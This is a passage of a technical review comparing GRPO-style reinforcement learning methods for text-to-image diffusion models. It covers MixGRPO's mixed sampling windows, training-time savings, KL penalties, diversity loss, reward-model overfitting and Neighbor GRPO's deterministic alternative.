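A moving window saves less time, because the part before it keeps its full number of steps and grows as the window advances. With r = 0.4 and partial steps rounded up, the rollout has 13 steps at the start of a 300-iteration run and 19 at the end. The average is 16, which matches the reported value. If the window reached the end of the trajectory, the rollout would again have 25 steps. Flash therefore gives less of a speedup to a developer who wants to train late steps.

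Computing the shared steps only once would save the most forward passes in the cases where Flash saves the fewest. With five steps before the window, Flash with r = 0.4 reduces the rollout from 300 forward passes to 192, and also computing those five steps only once would reduce it to 137.

The 71% reduction advertised in the paper is for the frozen version of Flash, which takes 83 seconds compared with DanceGRPO's 291. The moving-window version saves 61%. Relative to MixGRPO, the frozen version saves 45% and the moving-window version saves 25%. Liu and colleagues' survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* attributes the 71% partly to a narrower window, but Flash and MixGRPO both train four steps, so all of Flash's saving over MixGRPO comes from the shorter rollout.

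### Whether the solver matters

The solver ablation in *MixGRPO* uses the moving window:

| Solver | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.367 | 0.236 | 1.570 | 3.403 |
| Second order, midpoint | 0.358 | 0.237 | 1.578 | 3.407 |
| Second order, Heun | 0.362 | 0.233 | 1.488 | 3.399 |
| Third order | 0.359 | 0.234 | 1.512 | 3.387 |

The paper adopts the midpoint version because it has the best result on three of the four scores. It beats the first-order solver only slightly on those three and is 0.009 lower on HPS-v2.1. Since the first-order solver is the same as Euler, fewer Euler steps after the window may work just as well, assuming all four runs used the same number of steps. The second-order solver probably produces more accurate images, as in the one-dimensional example, but GRPO only needs the scores to rank the images in a group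 sensibly.

A second ablation varies the length of the rollout:

| Window | Rollout steps | Seconds per image | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 19 on average | 7.3 | 0.357 | 1.564 |
| Moving | 16 on average | 6.4 | 0.362 | 1.578 |
| Moving | 13 on average | 5.5 | 0.344 | 1.447 |
| Frozen | 12 | 4.9 | 0.353 | 1.588 |
| Frozen | 10 | 4.2 | 0.359 | 1.548 |
| Frozen | 8 | 3.8 | 0.357 | 1.624 |

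With the frozen window, the run with eight steps scores at least as high on both measures as the run with all 25. With the moving window, the scores drop clearly at an average of 13 steps. This may be because very few steps remain after the window late in the run. An r of 0.2 would reproduce the average of 13, and at the last window position it would leave only two steps between t = 0.67 and the finished image. But the frozen run with eight steps also takes long steps without scoring lower, so the drop could be partly chance.

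### Fewer steps throughout

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues use denoising reduction, which shortens the whole trajectory instead of part of it. Cutting training rollouts from 40 steps to 10 made training more than four times as fast on object composition, text rendering and human preference, with the same final reward. Using five steps gave no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed learning.

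Every step in Flow-GRPO is stochastic and trained, so a shorter trajectory reduces the rollout and the update by the same factor. Using a quarter of the steps can make an iteration at most about four times as fast. These tests measure speedup by comparing reward against training time, so any speedup beyond a factor of four must come from learning more per iteration. Liu and colleagues say that the lower-quality samples from shorter trajectories accelerated optimisation, contrary to what one might expect. The runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether the same speedup holds with one.

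Denoising reduction works with mixed sampling. *MixGRPO* tests the combination on SD3.5-M with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. It also compares both GRPO methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better image of a pair. Offline DPO uses a fixed model to generate the pairs, and online DPO updates that model during training.

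| Method | Rollout steps | Trained steps | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M before training | – | – | 0.307 | 0.227 | 1.163 |
| Offline DPO | 40 | 40 | 0.304 | 0.222 | 1.452 |
| Online DPO | 40 | 40 | 0.313 | 0.221 | 1.500 |
| Flow-GRPO | 10 | 10 | 0.331 | 0.232 | 1.457 |
| MixGRPO | 10 | 4 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 1.485 |

MixGRPO beats Flow-GRPO on all three scores with four trained steps instead of ten. The comparison doesn't include training times, but if a trained step again takes almost four times as long as a rollout step, each iteration would take about 47% less time. The paper describes MixGRPO as better than DPO in both speed and performance, but online DPO has the highest ImageReward, at 1.500. Both versions of DPO have a lower PickScore than the untrained model, so MixGRPO is still better overall.

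### Timings from other groups

*Neighbor GRPO*, a paper from a different group, reports timings on 32 H800 GPUs for MixGRPO with 14 trained steps instead of the usual four. With 14, MixGRPO takes as long as DanceGRPO. This confirms that switching some steps to deterministic sampling saves no time unless fewer steps are also trained.

The last column below comes from fitting the same kind of timing model to two of the runs, DanceGRPO and the 25-step Neighbor GRPO run. The fit gives 4.1 seconds per rollout step and 9.6 seconds per trained step. Neighbor GRPO can share one update evaluation among several images, so its number of trained steps per image may not be a whole number.

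| Method | Rollout steps | Trained steps per image | Reported | Cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 14 | 238 s | 238 s (fitted) |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 14 | 238 s | 238 s |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 4 | 142 s | 142 s (fitted) |
| Neighbor GRPO | 16 | 3 | 106 s | 95 s |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 1.33 | 45 s | 46 s |
| MixGRPO-Flash, frozen window | 8 | 4 | 129 s | 72 s |

The 25-step Neighbor GRPO run takes 40% less time than DanceGRPO. It has the same number of rollout steps and trained steps as standard MixGRPO, so 40% is a reasonable estimate of the time MixGRPO would save on this system.

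Flash with the frozen window takes 129 seconds, 46% less than DanceGRPO, whereas *MixGRPO* reports a 71% saving. That is nearly twice as long as its number of passes would suggest, so something else must slow it down, perhaps a less efficient implementation of the solver. This independent test therefore does not support the 71% figure, which comes from the paper's own timings.

*Neighbor GRPO* states that the update takes most of the training time. That is true for DanceGRPO, where the update takes 56% of the time according to the fitted model. With four trained steps, the update's share falls to 27%, so a method that already trains only a few steps can save a larger share of its training time by shortening the rollout.

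The savings reported for other methods can also change when someone else measures them. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, BranchGRPO takes 55% less training time than DanceGRPO. *Neighbor GRPO* reports that BranchGRPO takes 249 seconds per iteration, slightly longer than DanceGRPO. BranchGRPO generates 16 images per prompt instead of 12, so it is about 21% faster per image, still well short of 55%.

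More recent timings show a smaller saving from mixed sampling when the rollout is already short. In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train FLUX.1-dev on eight GPUs with six sampling steps. An iteration takes 119.4 seconds with Flow-GRPO and 106.5 seconds with MixGRPO, a saving of 11%. A window of four would leave only two steps to skip. Based on MixGRPO's own timings, the expected saving would be about 26% with that window and about 13% with a window of five, so the window may have been larger than usual or other work may have taken up more of the iteration.

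TMPO, the method Li and colleagues propose, saves more by sharing steps between images. They report up to 27% less training time than earlier methods. TMPO makes three steps stochastic and draws three different noise samples at each, so one trajectory branches into 27 images. If the branches come at the first three of the six steps, the rollout needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 3 × 27 = 94 forward passes, compared with 162 for 27 separate trajectories. TMPO also changes the training objective, but sharing steps would save time with ordinary GRPO too.

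The documentation for verl-omni gives two rough timings for Qwen-Image. A training step takes about 7 minutes with 10 sampling steps and a window of two, and about 23 minutes with 50 sampling steps and a window of four. If the time is again proportional to the number of steps, each sampling step takes about 0.3 minutes and each trained step about 2. The rollout would then take 3 of the 7 minutes in the first case and 15 of the 23 in the second. Two timings are too few to test this assumption, and neither comes from a run that trains every step, so they don't measure how much time the window saves.

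### Time to reach a given reward

Faster iterations save training time only if the model doesn't need many more of them. By the timings in *MixGRPO*, MixGRPO reaches a given reward sooner than DanceGRPO if it needs fewer than 1.9 times as many iterations. For Flash with a frozen window, the limit is 3.5 times. All three were trained for 300 iterations, which took MixGRPO 52% and Flash 29% as long as DanceGRPO. MixGRPO and Flash both scored higher than DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward, so they probably reached its final scores on these measures even sooner. The paper's table gives only the final scores, so the exact saving is unknown.

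It is less clear whether DanceGRPO with four random steps saves training time. Each iteration takes about half as long as in the 14-step version, but after 300 iterations its ImageReward has risen by 0.247 instead of 0.348. It could run for almost 600 iterations in the time the 14-step version needs for 300. Whether it would catch up depends on whether its reward keeps rising, which can't be determined from a single final score.

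A method with slower iterations can still learn faster when measured by training time, as TempFlow-GRPO did. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with a suitable KL penalty can match the reward of one trained without it, but takes longer. A method may therefore appear faster partly because its penalty is weaker, so a fair test should plot reward against GPU hours with the same penalty for both methods.

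## Diversity and overfitting to the reward

Training optimised most of the scores compared so far. They may have risen because the pictures improved, but a model can also raise them by exploiting a scorer's flaws or by making the same high-scoring picture every time. To detect this, developers need to measure how much the trained model's pictures vary and how well they score on rewards not used in training.

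### Variety in a group and variety across seeds

"Diversity" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to variety among the images in one training group, which GRPO needs because it learns by comparing them. It can also refer to variety among the images a trained model makes for one prompt from different seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise), which is the only kind users see.

A figure in *MixGRPO* shows that the sampled images go from widely spread to concentrated as the window moves towards later steps. This is expected, since late noise changes only details. The paper doesn't measure the diversity of the trained model's images, so it doesn't show whether they are more or less varied than those of a model trained with noise at every step.

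A model can still make varied pictures for a prompt when the pictures within each group are similar. The total variance of its pictures for a prompt is the average variance within groups plus the variance between group averages. In the one-dimensional example with the window from iteration 130, these parts were 0.32 and 0.68, so most of the variety came from the starting noise, which is the same for every picture in a group.

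Confining the noise to a window could even preserve variety. Suppose the reward in that example is −y²/2, where y is the finished value, so values near 0 score highest, and training finds the best solution under a KL penalty of weight 1. The variance of the finished values falls from 1 to 0.50 if every step is stochastic, but only to 0.63 if just the window is stochastic and the other steps stay fixed, because the window's noise can't move each sample as far from where its starting noise leads. The average reward is also lower with the window, at −0.31 instead of −0.25. In a real network, the other steps change too because they share weights with the window, and the window moves during training, so theory doesn't settle which method preserves more variety.

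A fair test would compare two models with the same reward, one from each kind of training, by generating many pictures per prompt from fresh starting noise. Both models should use the deterministic sampler, so that sampling noise doesn't add variety. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set, would be a suitable measure. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu and colleagues, reports that DiverseGRPO raised this score by 13% to 18% at matching quality.

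### What the KL penalty preserves

The clearest evidence on overfitting comes from *Flow-GRPO*, where Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. They measured each trained reward on its task's test prompts and the other scores on DrawBench. One of these scores, DeQA, uses a multimodal model to rate distortions, damaged textures and similar flaws.

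| Training reward | KL penalty | Trained reward | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| OCR accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| OCR accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
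| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The GenEval runs reach 0.95 both with and without the penalty, so the trained reward alone can't show that the model trained without it is badly damaged. Without the penalty, DeQA falls from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward falls by about half, whereas with it DeQA barely changes and ImageReward improves. Text rendering follows the same pattern with smaller losses.

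The PickScore runs fail differently. Without the penalty, image quality stays high, but the pictures converge to a single style, and different seeds give nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues attribute the high quality to the overlap between PickScore and the scores they used for checking. None of the scores in the table measures the loss of variety, because each is computed from one picture at a time. The evidence for the collapse is a set of example pictures, so the extent of the collapse is unknown.

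Liu and colleagues also argue that the penalty does more than early stopping would. Stopping an unpenalised run before quality falls would mean accepting a lower reward. The penalised runs reached the same high reward as unpenalised runs without losing quality, although they took longer. The penalty needs tuning, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

It is somewhat surprising that such a small penalty prevents the collapse. Suppose a prompt allows two equally common styles and the scorer rates one slightly higher. A model that makes only that style has a KL divergence of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, from the original model. With β = 0.01, Flow-GRPO's value for human preference, this minimum lowers the objective by only 0.007. If style is the main difference within the group, pictures in the higher-rated style have an advantage of about +1, so the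 gain from collapsing should far exceed the penalty. The penalty presumably works because changing the style changes the velocity slightly in tens of thousands of coordinates, and these changes add up to a divergence much larger than the minimum. The same β may therefore preserve variety in one model but not in another.

These results suggest that methods without such a penalty could also lose image quality. MixGRPO's final objective includes a KL penalty, but it resets to zero at every iteration, so it doesn't hold the weights near their pretrained values. DanceGRPO has no KL penalty by default, because Xue and colleagues found that omitting it made little difference to performance. The GenEval runs show that image quality can collapse even when omitting the penalty makes little difference to the trained reward.

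Xue and colleagues also show pictures of a boy on a bicycle generated from several seeds, and note that the pictures tend to look alike after training. Their method, DanceGRPO, adds noise at every step, so confining noise to a window did not cause this loss of variety.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several ways to reduce the loss of diversity. DiverseGRPO clusters the pictures in a group by meaning and adds a bonus of λ/|C| to each reward, where |C| is the size of the picture's cluster and λ sets the strength of the bonus. If nine of 12 pictures are photographs and three are paintings, each painting gets three times the bonus of a photograph. The bonus would probably do little in MixGRPO once the window is late, because all 12 pictures would then have nearly the same content. DiverseGRPO also strengthens the KL penalty at early steps, where the layout forms. MixGRPO's window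 begins at those steps, so the stronger penalty may suit it better than the bonus.

Another method in the survey, GARDO, updates the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the trained model. This is a compromise between Flow-GRPO, which keeps the reference fixed, and MixGRPO, which resets it at every iteration. GARDO also penalises images the reward model is uncertain about, since the trained model can get inflated scores on them.

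### Scores that training did not use

*MixGRPO* trains FLUX.1-dev in two further experiments, once on HPS-v2.1 alone and once on HPS-v2.1 together with the CLIP score, and tests each model on held-out rewards.

| Training reward | Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FLUX.1-dev | 0.313 | 0.388 | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| HPS-v2.1 | DanceGRPO | 0.367 | 0.349 | 0.227 | 1.141 | 3.270 |
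| HPS-v2.1 | MixGRPO | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.228 | 1.396 | 3.370 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | DanceGRPO | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.228 | 1.314 | 3.377 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | MixGRPO | 0.349 | 0.415 | 0.229 | 1.416 | 3.430 |

The paper lists the CLIP score as "in-domain" throughout, but it is held out in the first experiment, which trains on HPS-v2.1 alone. There it falls from 0.388 to 0.372 with MixGRPO and to 0.349 with DanceGRPO. MixGRPO leaves UnifiedReward unchanged and hardly changes PickScore, so ImageReward is the only held-out score that it clearly improves. The images score higher on HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward but match their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP.

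In this experiment, MixGRPO does better than DanceGRPO on every held-out score and also reaches a slightly higher HPS-v2.1, so its advantage doesn't come from raising the trained reward less. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, however, DanceGRPO had the better CLIP score and UnifiedReward after training on HPS-v2.1 alone. But it had also raised HPS-v2.1 less, so it may have moved less far from the original model. The two comparisons don't establish that mixed sampling overfits less.

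Adding the CLIP score as a second reward helps both methods. MixGRPO gives up 0.024 on HPS-v2.1 but improves on all the other scores, including the three that remain held out. Xue and colleagues found a similar trade with DanceGRPO, and they also measured GenEval, which doesn't depend on learned preferences:

| Base model | Training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
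| FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS-v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |

Training FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 alone lowers its GenEval score by almost 0.1. Xue and colleagues also call the resulting pictures unnatural and "oily", and say that adding the CLIP score keeps them more realistic. The same reward improves every score for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and weaker diffusion model. A likely explanation is that a weak model can raise HPS-v2.1 by following its prompts better, while FLUX.1-dev already follows them fairly well and gains more by changing its style. A reward that worked well for one model may therefore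 not be safe for a stronger one.

Some held-out scores are also more independent of the training reward than others. HPS-v2.1, PickScore and ImageReward all predict human preferences between generated pictures, so they probably share some biases. A rise in one after training on another is weaker evidence of better pictures than a rise in GenEval would be. Human judgement is stronger evidence still. Xue and colleagues report that artists consistently preferred the trained FLUX model's pictures on 240 prompts. *MixGRPO* relies on automatic scores and example pictures.

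### Letting the original model finish the picture

*MixGRPO* reduces reward hacking at generation time with hybrid inference, in which the trained model runs the first part of the sampling steps and the original model runs the rest. The paper credits the idea to a discussion on Flow-GRPO's code repository. It recommends using the trained model for the first 80% of the steps, based on the scores below and on example pictures. The training run used all four scores as rewards.

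| Share of steps by the trained model | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.313 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.369 |
| PickScore | 0.226 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| ImageReward | 1.089 | 1.598 | 1.610 | 1.607 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.369 | 3.407 | 3.411 | 3.378 |

If the trained model also takes the last 20% of the steps, HPS-v2.1 rises by another 0.003, PickScore stays the same and UnifiedReward falls by 0.033. This reduces the UnifiedReward gain from training from 0.042 to 0.009, even though UnifiedReward was one of the training rewards. By these scores, the trained model seems to improve the layout and content of a picture but make its finish slightly worse.

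The paper's other scores probably also come from this combination of two models. *MixGRPO* mentions applying hybrid inference to the baselines as well, for fairness, and the scores in the 80% column match those of the τ = 20 run in the window-interval ablation on all four rewards. A developer who uses only the trained model would therefore probably get slightly different results, with a lower UnifiedReward. This also applies to the held-out scores. After training on HPS-v2.1 alone, UnifiedReward is 3.370, the same as the base value, and it could well be lower without the original model.

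The comparison isn't entirely fair, even though every method uses the same procedure. DanceGRPO trains on steps chosen randomly from the whole trajectory, so hybrid inference discards some of what it learned directly. MixGRPO's window normally doesn't reach the last 20% of the steps in 300 iterations, so MixGRPO loses only the side effects of training on earlier steps. The 80% share was chosen by testing the MixGRPO model, and another share might suit DanceGRPO better.

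The τ = 20 run also provides evidence about these side effects. Its window covered steps 1 to 18 of 25, so the loss never included the last five steps. If the evaluation spaced its steps as in training, any change in those five steps came from weights that the network shares between steps. The fall in UnifiedReward is thus a measured case of harm outside the window.

Hybrid inference also makes one earlier result harder to interpret. With a stride of 4, MixGRPO's window reached the end of the trajectory halfway through the run and stayed there for 150 iterations, yet the scores remained high. If the evaluation used the 80% share, the original model ran exactly the steps that those iterations trained. In that case, the high scores show that late training did little harm to the earlier steps, but not how it affected the late ones.

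Hybrid inference needs both sets of weights, which take up 24 GB each for a 12-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format. Developers who train with LoRA can avoid needing a second full set by switching off the added weights for the last steps.

### How normalisation magnifies small differences

A late window produces groups of nearly identical pictures, whose rewards differ only slightly. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as they would be for very different pictures. This is a problem if the small differences in reward mostly reflect the scorer's errors rather than differences in quality.

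Suppose the reward is the picture's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that the standard deviation of quality is 1 in a group with an early window and 0.1 in a group with a late window. The errors are the same size in both groups because the scorer reacts to texture.

| Window | Standard deviation of rewards | Correlation of advantage with quality | Correlation of advantage with error |
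|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Late | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

In the late group, 90% of the variance in the advantages comes from the scorer's errors. The division gives both groups equal influence on training; without it, the late group would have less than a third of the early group's influence.

Random errors would average out over many groups and only slow learning, but systematic errors accumulate. For example, if a scorer rates sharper brushwork slightly higher, it rewards the sharper pictures in every late group, and the model keeps moving toward sharper brushwork.

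The problem also arises when a model is trained on several rewards. MixGRPO and DanceGRPO normalise each reward separately before adding the advantages, which stops a reward with a larger numerical scale from dominating. But a scorer that gives the images almost identical scores then has as much influence as one whose scores differ clearly.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a related problem, which the Pro-GRPO paper calls reward clustering. The survey states that rewards in a narrow range leave the normalised advantages close to zero, but this happens only if the rewards are exactly equal or the program adds a constant to the divisor that is large compared with their spread. Otherwise normalisation restores the advantages to full size, and the problem is their poor quality. Pro-GRPO generates more pictures than it needs and keeps a varied selection, which should help in either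 case. With a late window, though, even a large group contains only variations of one composition.

The experiments don't clearly confirm that late windows cause more overfitting. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of trained steps, described earlier, training the last eight of 16 steps lowered the held-out CLIP score by only 0.007, while training the first four lowered it by 0.040. Training the early steps also raised HPS-v2.1 somewhat more, but the CLIP scores differed much more. Early noise can change a picture's content, so a model trained on it can also learn to ignore parts of the prompt. Training the late steps may instead damage texture, which the CLIP score hardly measures.

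Developers can reduce the magnification by dividing by a standard deviation computed over many groups, as Savani and colleagues do across steps and images. Groups whose rewards differ little then keep small advantages. Developers can also move the window faster once it reaches the late sampling steps, as *MixGRPO*'s exponential-decay schedule would do with stronger settings than the published ones.

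### Rewarded noise

In preliminary experiments for *MixGRPO*, ordinary stochastic steps left grain in the images that could lead to reward hacking, with PickScore and HPS-v2.1 rewarding fine texture over coherent structure. The paper gives this as a reason for trying CPS but reports no measurements of the effect.

Some support comes from Xue and colleagues, who found that a noise level above 0.3 sometimes led to noisy images after training. They evaluate with a deterministic sampler, which can't have added this noise, so the model must have learned to produce it.

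Mixed sampling should reduce the problem while the window is early, because the deterministic steps that follow remove most of the grain before scoring. This protection shrinks as the window moves later and disappears when the window reaches the last step. The risks from noise artefacts and magnified differences therefore both grow towards the end of the trajectory.

### Different starting noises in DanceGRPO

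Xue and colleagues also report that giving the videos in a group different starting noises always led to reward hacking and instability when they trained HunyuanVideo. They therefore use the same starting noise for all samples from one prompt, as MixGRPO does.

Their paper doesn't explain the effect. One possible cause is the random error that different starting noises add to the gradient. Without a KL penalty, many such errors could push the weights far from their pretrained values. But this would explain instability better than it would explain why quality falls while the reward rises, so there may be another cause.

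The finding may not extend to images. Flow-GRPO's option to share the starting noise came after its paper, so the paper's results presumably come from different starting noises, and its penalised runs still kept their image quality. Xue and colleagues illustrate the failure with a single video prompt and give no scores for it. Sharing the noise also doesn't ensure variety across seeds, because Xue and colleagues' pictures became more alike even with shared noise. When the noise is shared, GRPO compares only pictures that start from the same noise, and the objective doesn't reward the model for producing different pictures from different starting noises.

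### Biased policy ratios

Clipping is supposed to stop a batch from changing the model too much, but the Gaussian policy causes the policy ratios to be spread unevenly around 1. In their survey, Liu and colleagues credit GRPO-Guard with the first systematic diagnosis of this problem in Flow-GRPO.

At one sampling step, let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and δ the change in the mean since the rollout. The old model reached the point μ_old + sε, so

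log ρ = ε·δ/s − ‖δ‖²/(2s²).

The second term is the KL divergence between the old and the new policy at that step. Calling it k, log ρ has a normal distribution with mean −k and variance 2k over fresh samples from the old model. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 from the earlier example, the ratios are spread as follows:

| k | Median ratio | Share below 0.8 | Share above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
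| 0.02 | 0.98 | 15% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 61% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 81% | 14% |

Clipping applies to pictures with a positive advantage only when the probability ratio is above 1.2, and to those with a negative advantage only when it is below 0.8. As k grows, clipping therefore blocks most of the updates that would make bad pictures less likely, but few that make good pictures more likely. Training continues to reinforce whatever the scorer rated highly, without the intended limit.

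The average of exact ratios over samples from the old model is always 1, so only their median falls during training. The survey's statement that the mean falls below 1 holds if a program averages the log-probability over the coordinates of the latent instead of summing it. DanceGRPO's clipping range of 0.0001 suggests that it averages too, since exact ratios would leave such a narrow range after almost any update. In a latent with 65,536 coordinates, k = 50 would then give ratios about 0.00076 below 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00015, so nearly all of them would lie below the lower clipping limit.

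GRPO-Guard divides the ratios by their mean, which re-centres them in the clipping range, and reweights the gradients. Ping and colleagues, whose Flow-Factory library includes the method, say the reweighting depends on the sampling step. This makes sense because the bias varies strongly along the trajectory. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and steps of equal length, a given change in velocity produces a k proportional to (1 − t)/t, which is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

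In its usual 300 iterations, MixGRPO trains only between t = 1 and t = 0.67, so it avoids the steps with the largest bias, which a window at the end of the trajectory would include. Confining noise to a window doesn't remove the bias, so GRPO-Guard's correction could in principle be useful there too.

### Whether the reward model is to blame

*MixGRPO* acknowledges reward hacking as a limitation, especially late in training, but attributes it mainly to the reward model and much less to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Its stated aim is to learn faster from existing, imperfect reward models, and it leaves better ones to future work.

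Some of the evidence supports this view. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, GenEval gives full marks to an ugly picture that shows them. Training FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone made its pictures oily, and adding the CLIP score to the reward made them more natural without any change to the algorithm. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes D²-Align, which corrects a scorer's stylistic bias and reduces the collapse to preferred styles.

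But the algorithm clearly matters too. Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval twice with the same reward model and reached 0.95 both times, yet DeQA was 4.01 with a KL penalty and 2.77 without one. In *MixGRPO*'s comparison, which used HPS-v2.1 as the reward for both methods, DanceGRPO's CLIP score fell more than twice as much as MixGRPO's. The paper could not claim this as an advantage of its method if hacking depended only on the reward model.

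A better reward model also wouldn't prevent the loss of variety. Even if a scorer always agreed with human judgement of a single picture, some picture would still score highest for each prompt, and a model that maximised the average reward without any penalty would make that picture from every seed. To prevent this, the objective has to reward variety directly or keep the model close to its original distribution. MixGRPO's final objective does neither, and hybrid inference restores the original model only for the last steps, when the layout and content are already fixed.

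## Training on rewards without stochastic steps

Several later methods train on rewards with a fully deterministic sampler. Stochastic steps are therefore not necessary, even though deterministic steps lack a step probability and training needs exploration. Neighbor GRPO keeps GRPO's objective but replaces the step probability. DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching don't use step probabilities and instead put the reward into the flow-matching loss.

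### GRPO as contrastive learning

Raising the probability of a stochastic step moves its mean towards the sampled point. *Neighbor GRPO* treats the deterministic step as an anchor and the noisy points around it as candidates. Training moves the anchor towards candidates that led to high rewards and away from the others, as contrastive learning does with similar and dissimilar examples.

This reading omits how the score correction changes with the weights, on the grounds that the change is close to zero after a small update. The correction's gradient is not zero, but including it only makes the update larger, by a factor of 1.245 for Flow-GRPO's schedule at a = 0.7, without changing its direction.

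The candidates are only reference points, so they don't have to come from a stochastic sampler. For the lighthouse prompt, one iteration of Neighbor GRPO works as follows:

1. The trainer draws one noise array ε* and makes 12 similar starting noises from it, ε_i = √(1 − σ²)·ε* + σ·δ_i, where each δ_i is fresh Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.3, any two of them have a correlation of 0.91.
2. A deterministic sampler turns them into 12 lighthouses and stores the noisy images along the way. DPM-Solver++ can run the whole trajectory, whereas MixGRPO uses it only after the window.
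3. The reward model scores the pictures, and the trainer computes advantages as usual.
4. The trainer picks a few of the trajectories as anchors and a few steps to train. At each of these steps, the current network takes one deterministic step from the anchor's stored image and arrives at x_θ.
5. A surrogate policy gives each of the 12 stored images x_i after that step the probability exp(−‖x_i − x_θ‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_θ‖²). The policy ratio uses this in place of the Gaussian probability.

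Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the normalising sum drops out of the first update, and the gradient with respect to x_θ is 2·Σ_i A_i x_i. A stochastic step from a shared noisy image gives a gradient proportional to the same sum, since its candidates differ only by their noise. The two methods therefore learn from a group in the same way but differ in what makes the candidates vary.

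In Neighbor GRPO, the deterministic flow turns small differences in starting noise into differences between noisy images. Let σ be the size of the perturbations to the starting noise, J the derivative of the noisy image with respect to the starting noise, and g the gradient of the final reward with respect to the noisy image. For small σ, the advantage-weighted sum of the differences between noisy images points on average along JJᵀg. The dot product of g with this vector is ‖Jᵀg‖², which is never negative, so to first order the update raises the reward.

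The surrogate is less convincing as a policy. In a latent with 65,536 coordinates and σ = 0.3, the squared distance between two starting noises is about 11,800, so the probability of moving from the anchor to a neighbour is about e^(−11,800). Sampling candidates from this policy would almost always return the anchor and give almost no gradient. The published objective instead gives all 12 candidates equal weight. It works as a distance loss, but its connection to policy gradients is looser than the paper claims. The argument that the surrogate preserves the marginals also holds only approximately.

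### Neighbor GRPO against DanceGRPO and MixGRPO

The main comparison uses FLUX.1-dev. Neighbor GRPO trained the model on rewards from HPS-v2.1, PickScore and ImageReward, and checked the results with the CLIP score, UnifiedReward and an aesthetic score.

| Method | Rollout steps | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | UnifiedReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | – | 0.310 | 0.227 | 1.131 | 0.389 | 3.211 | 6.108 |
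| DanceGRPO | 25 | 0.371 | 0.231 | 1.306 | 0.364 | 3.156 | 6.552 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 0.366 | 0.235 | 1.604 | 0.382 | 3.257 | 6.623 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 1.571 | 0.385 | 3.262 | 6.669 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 8 | 0.343 | 0.228 | 1.409 | 0.374 | 3.148 | 6.770 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 0.366 | 0.234 | 1.640 | 0.391 | 3.334 | 6.621 |

With 25 steps, MixGRPO is still ahead on all three trained rewards, while Neighbor GRPO leads on the three checks by small margins. With eight steps, Neighbor GRPO beats MixGRPO-Flash on everything except the aesthetic score and takes about a third as long per iteration. The DanceGRPO and 25-step MixGRPO scores come from released checkpoints, so their training may have differed in other ways besides the method.

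In separate runs with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward, Neighbor GRPO reached 0.379, MixGRPO 0.371 and DanceGRPO 0.356. BranchGRPO, which uses stochastic steps, also reached 0.379. All four ended with a lower CLIP score and UnifiedReward than the model before reward training, so Neighbor GRPO still overfit to the reward without the noise. In a study, 46 users preferred Neighbor GRPO's pictures in 72% of comparisons with one method and 61% with another, presumably DanceGRPO and MixGRPO respectively.

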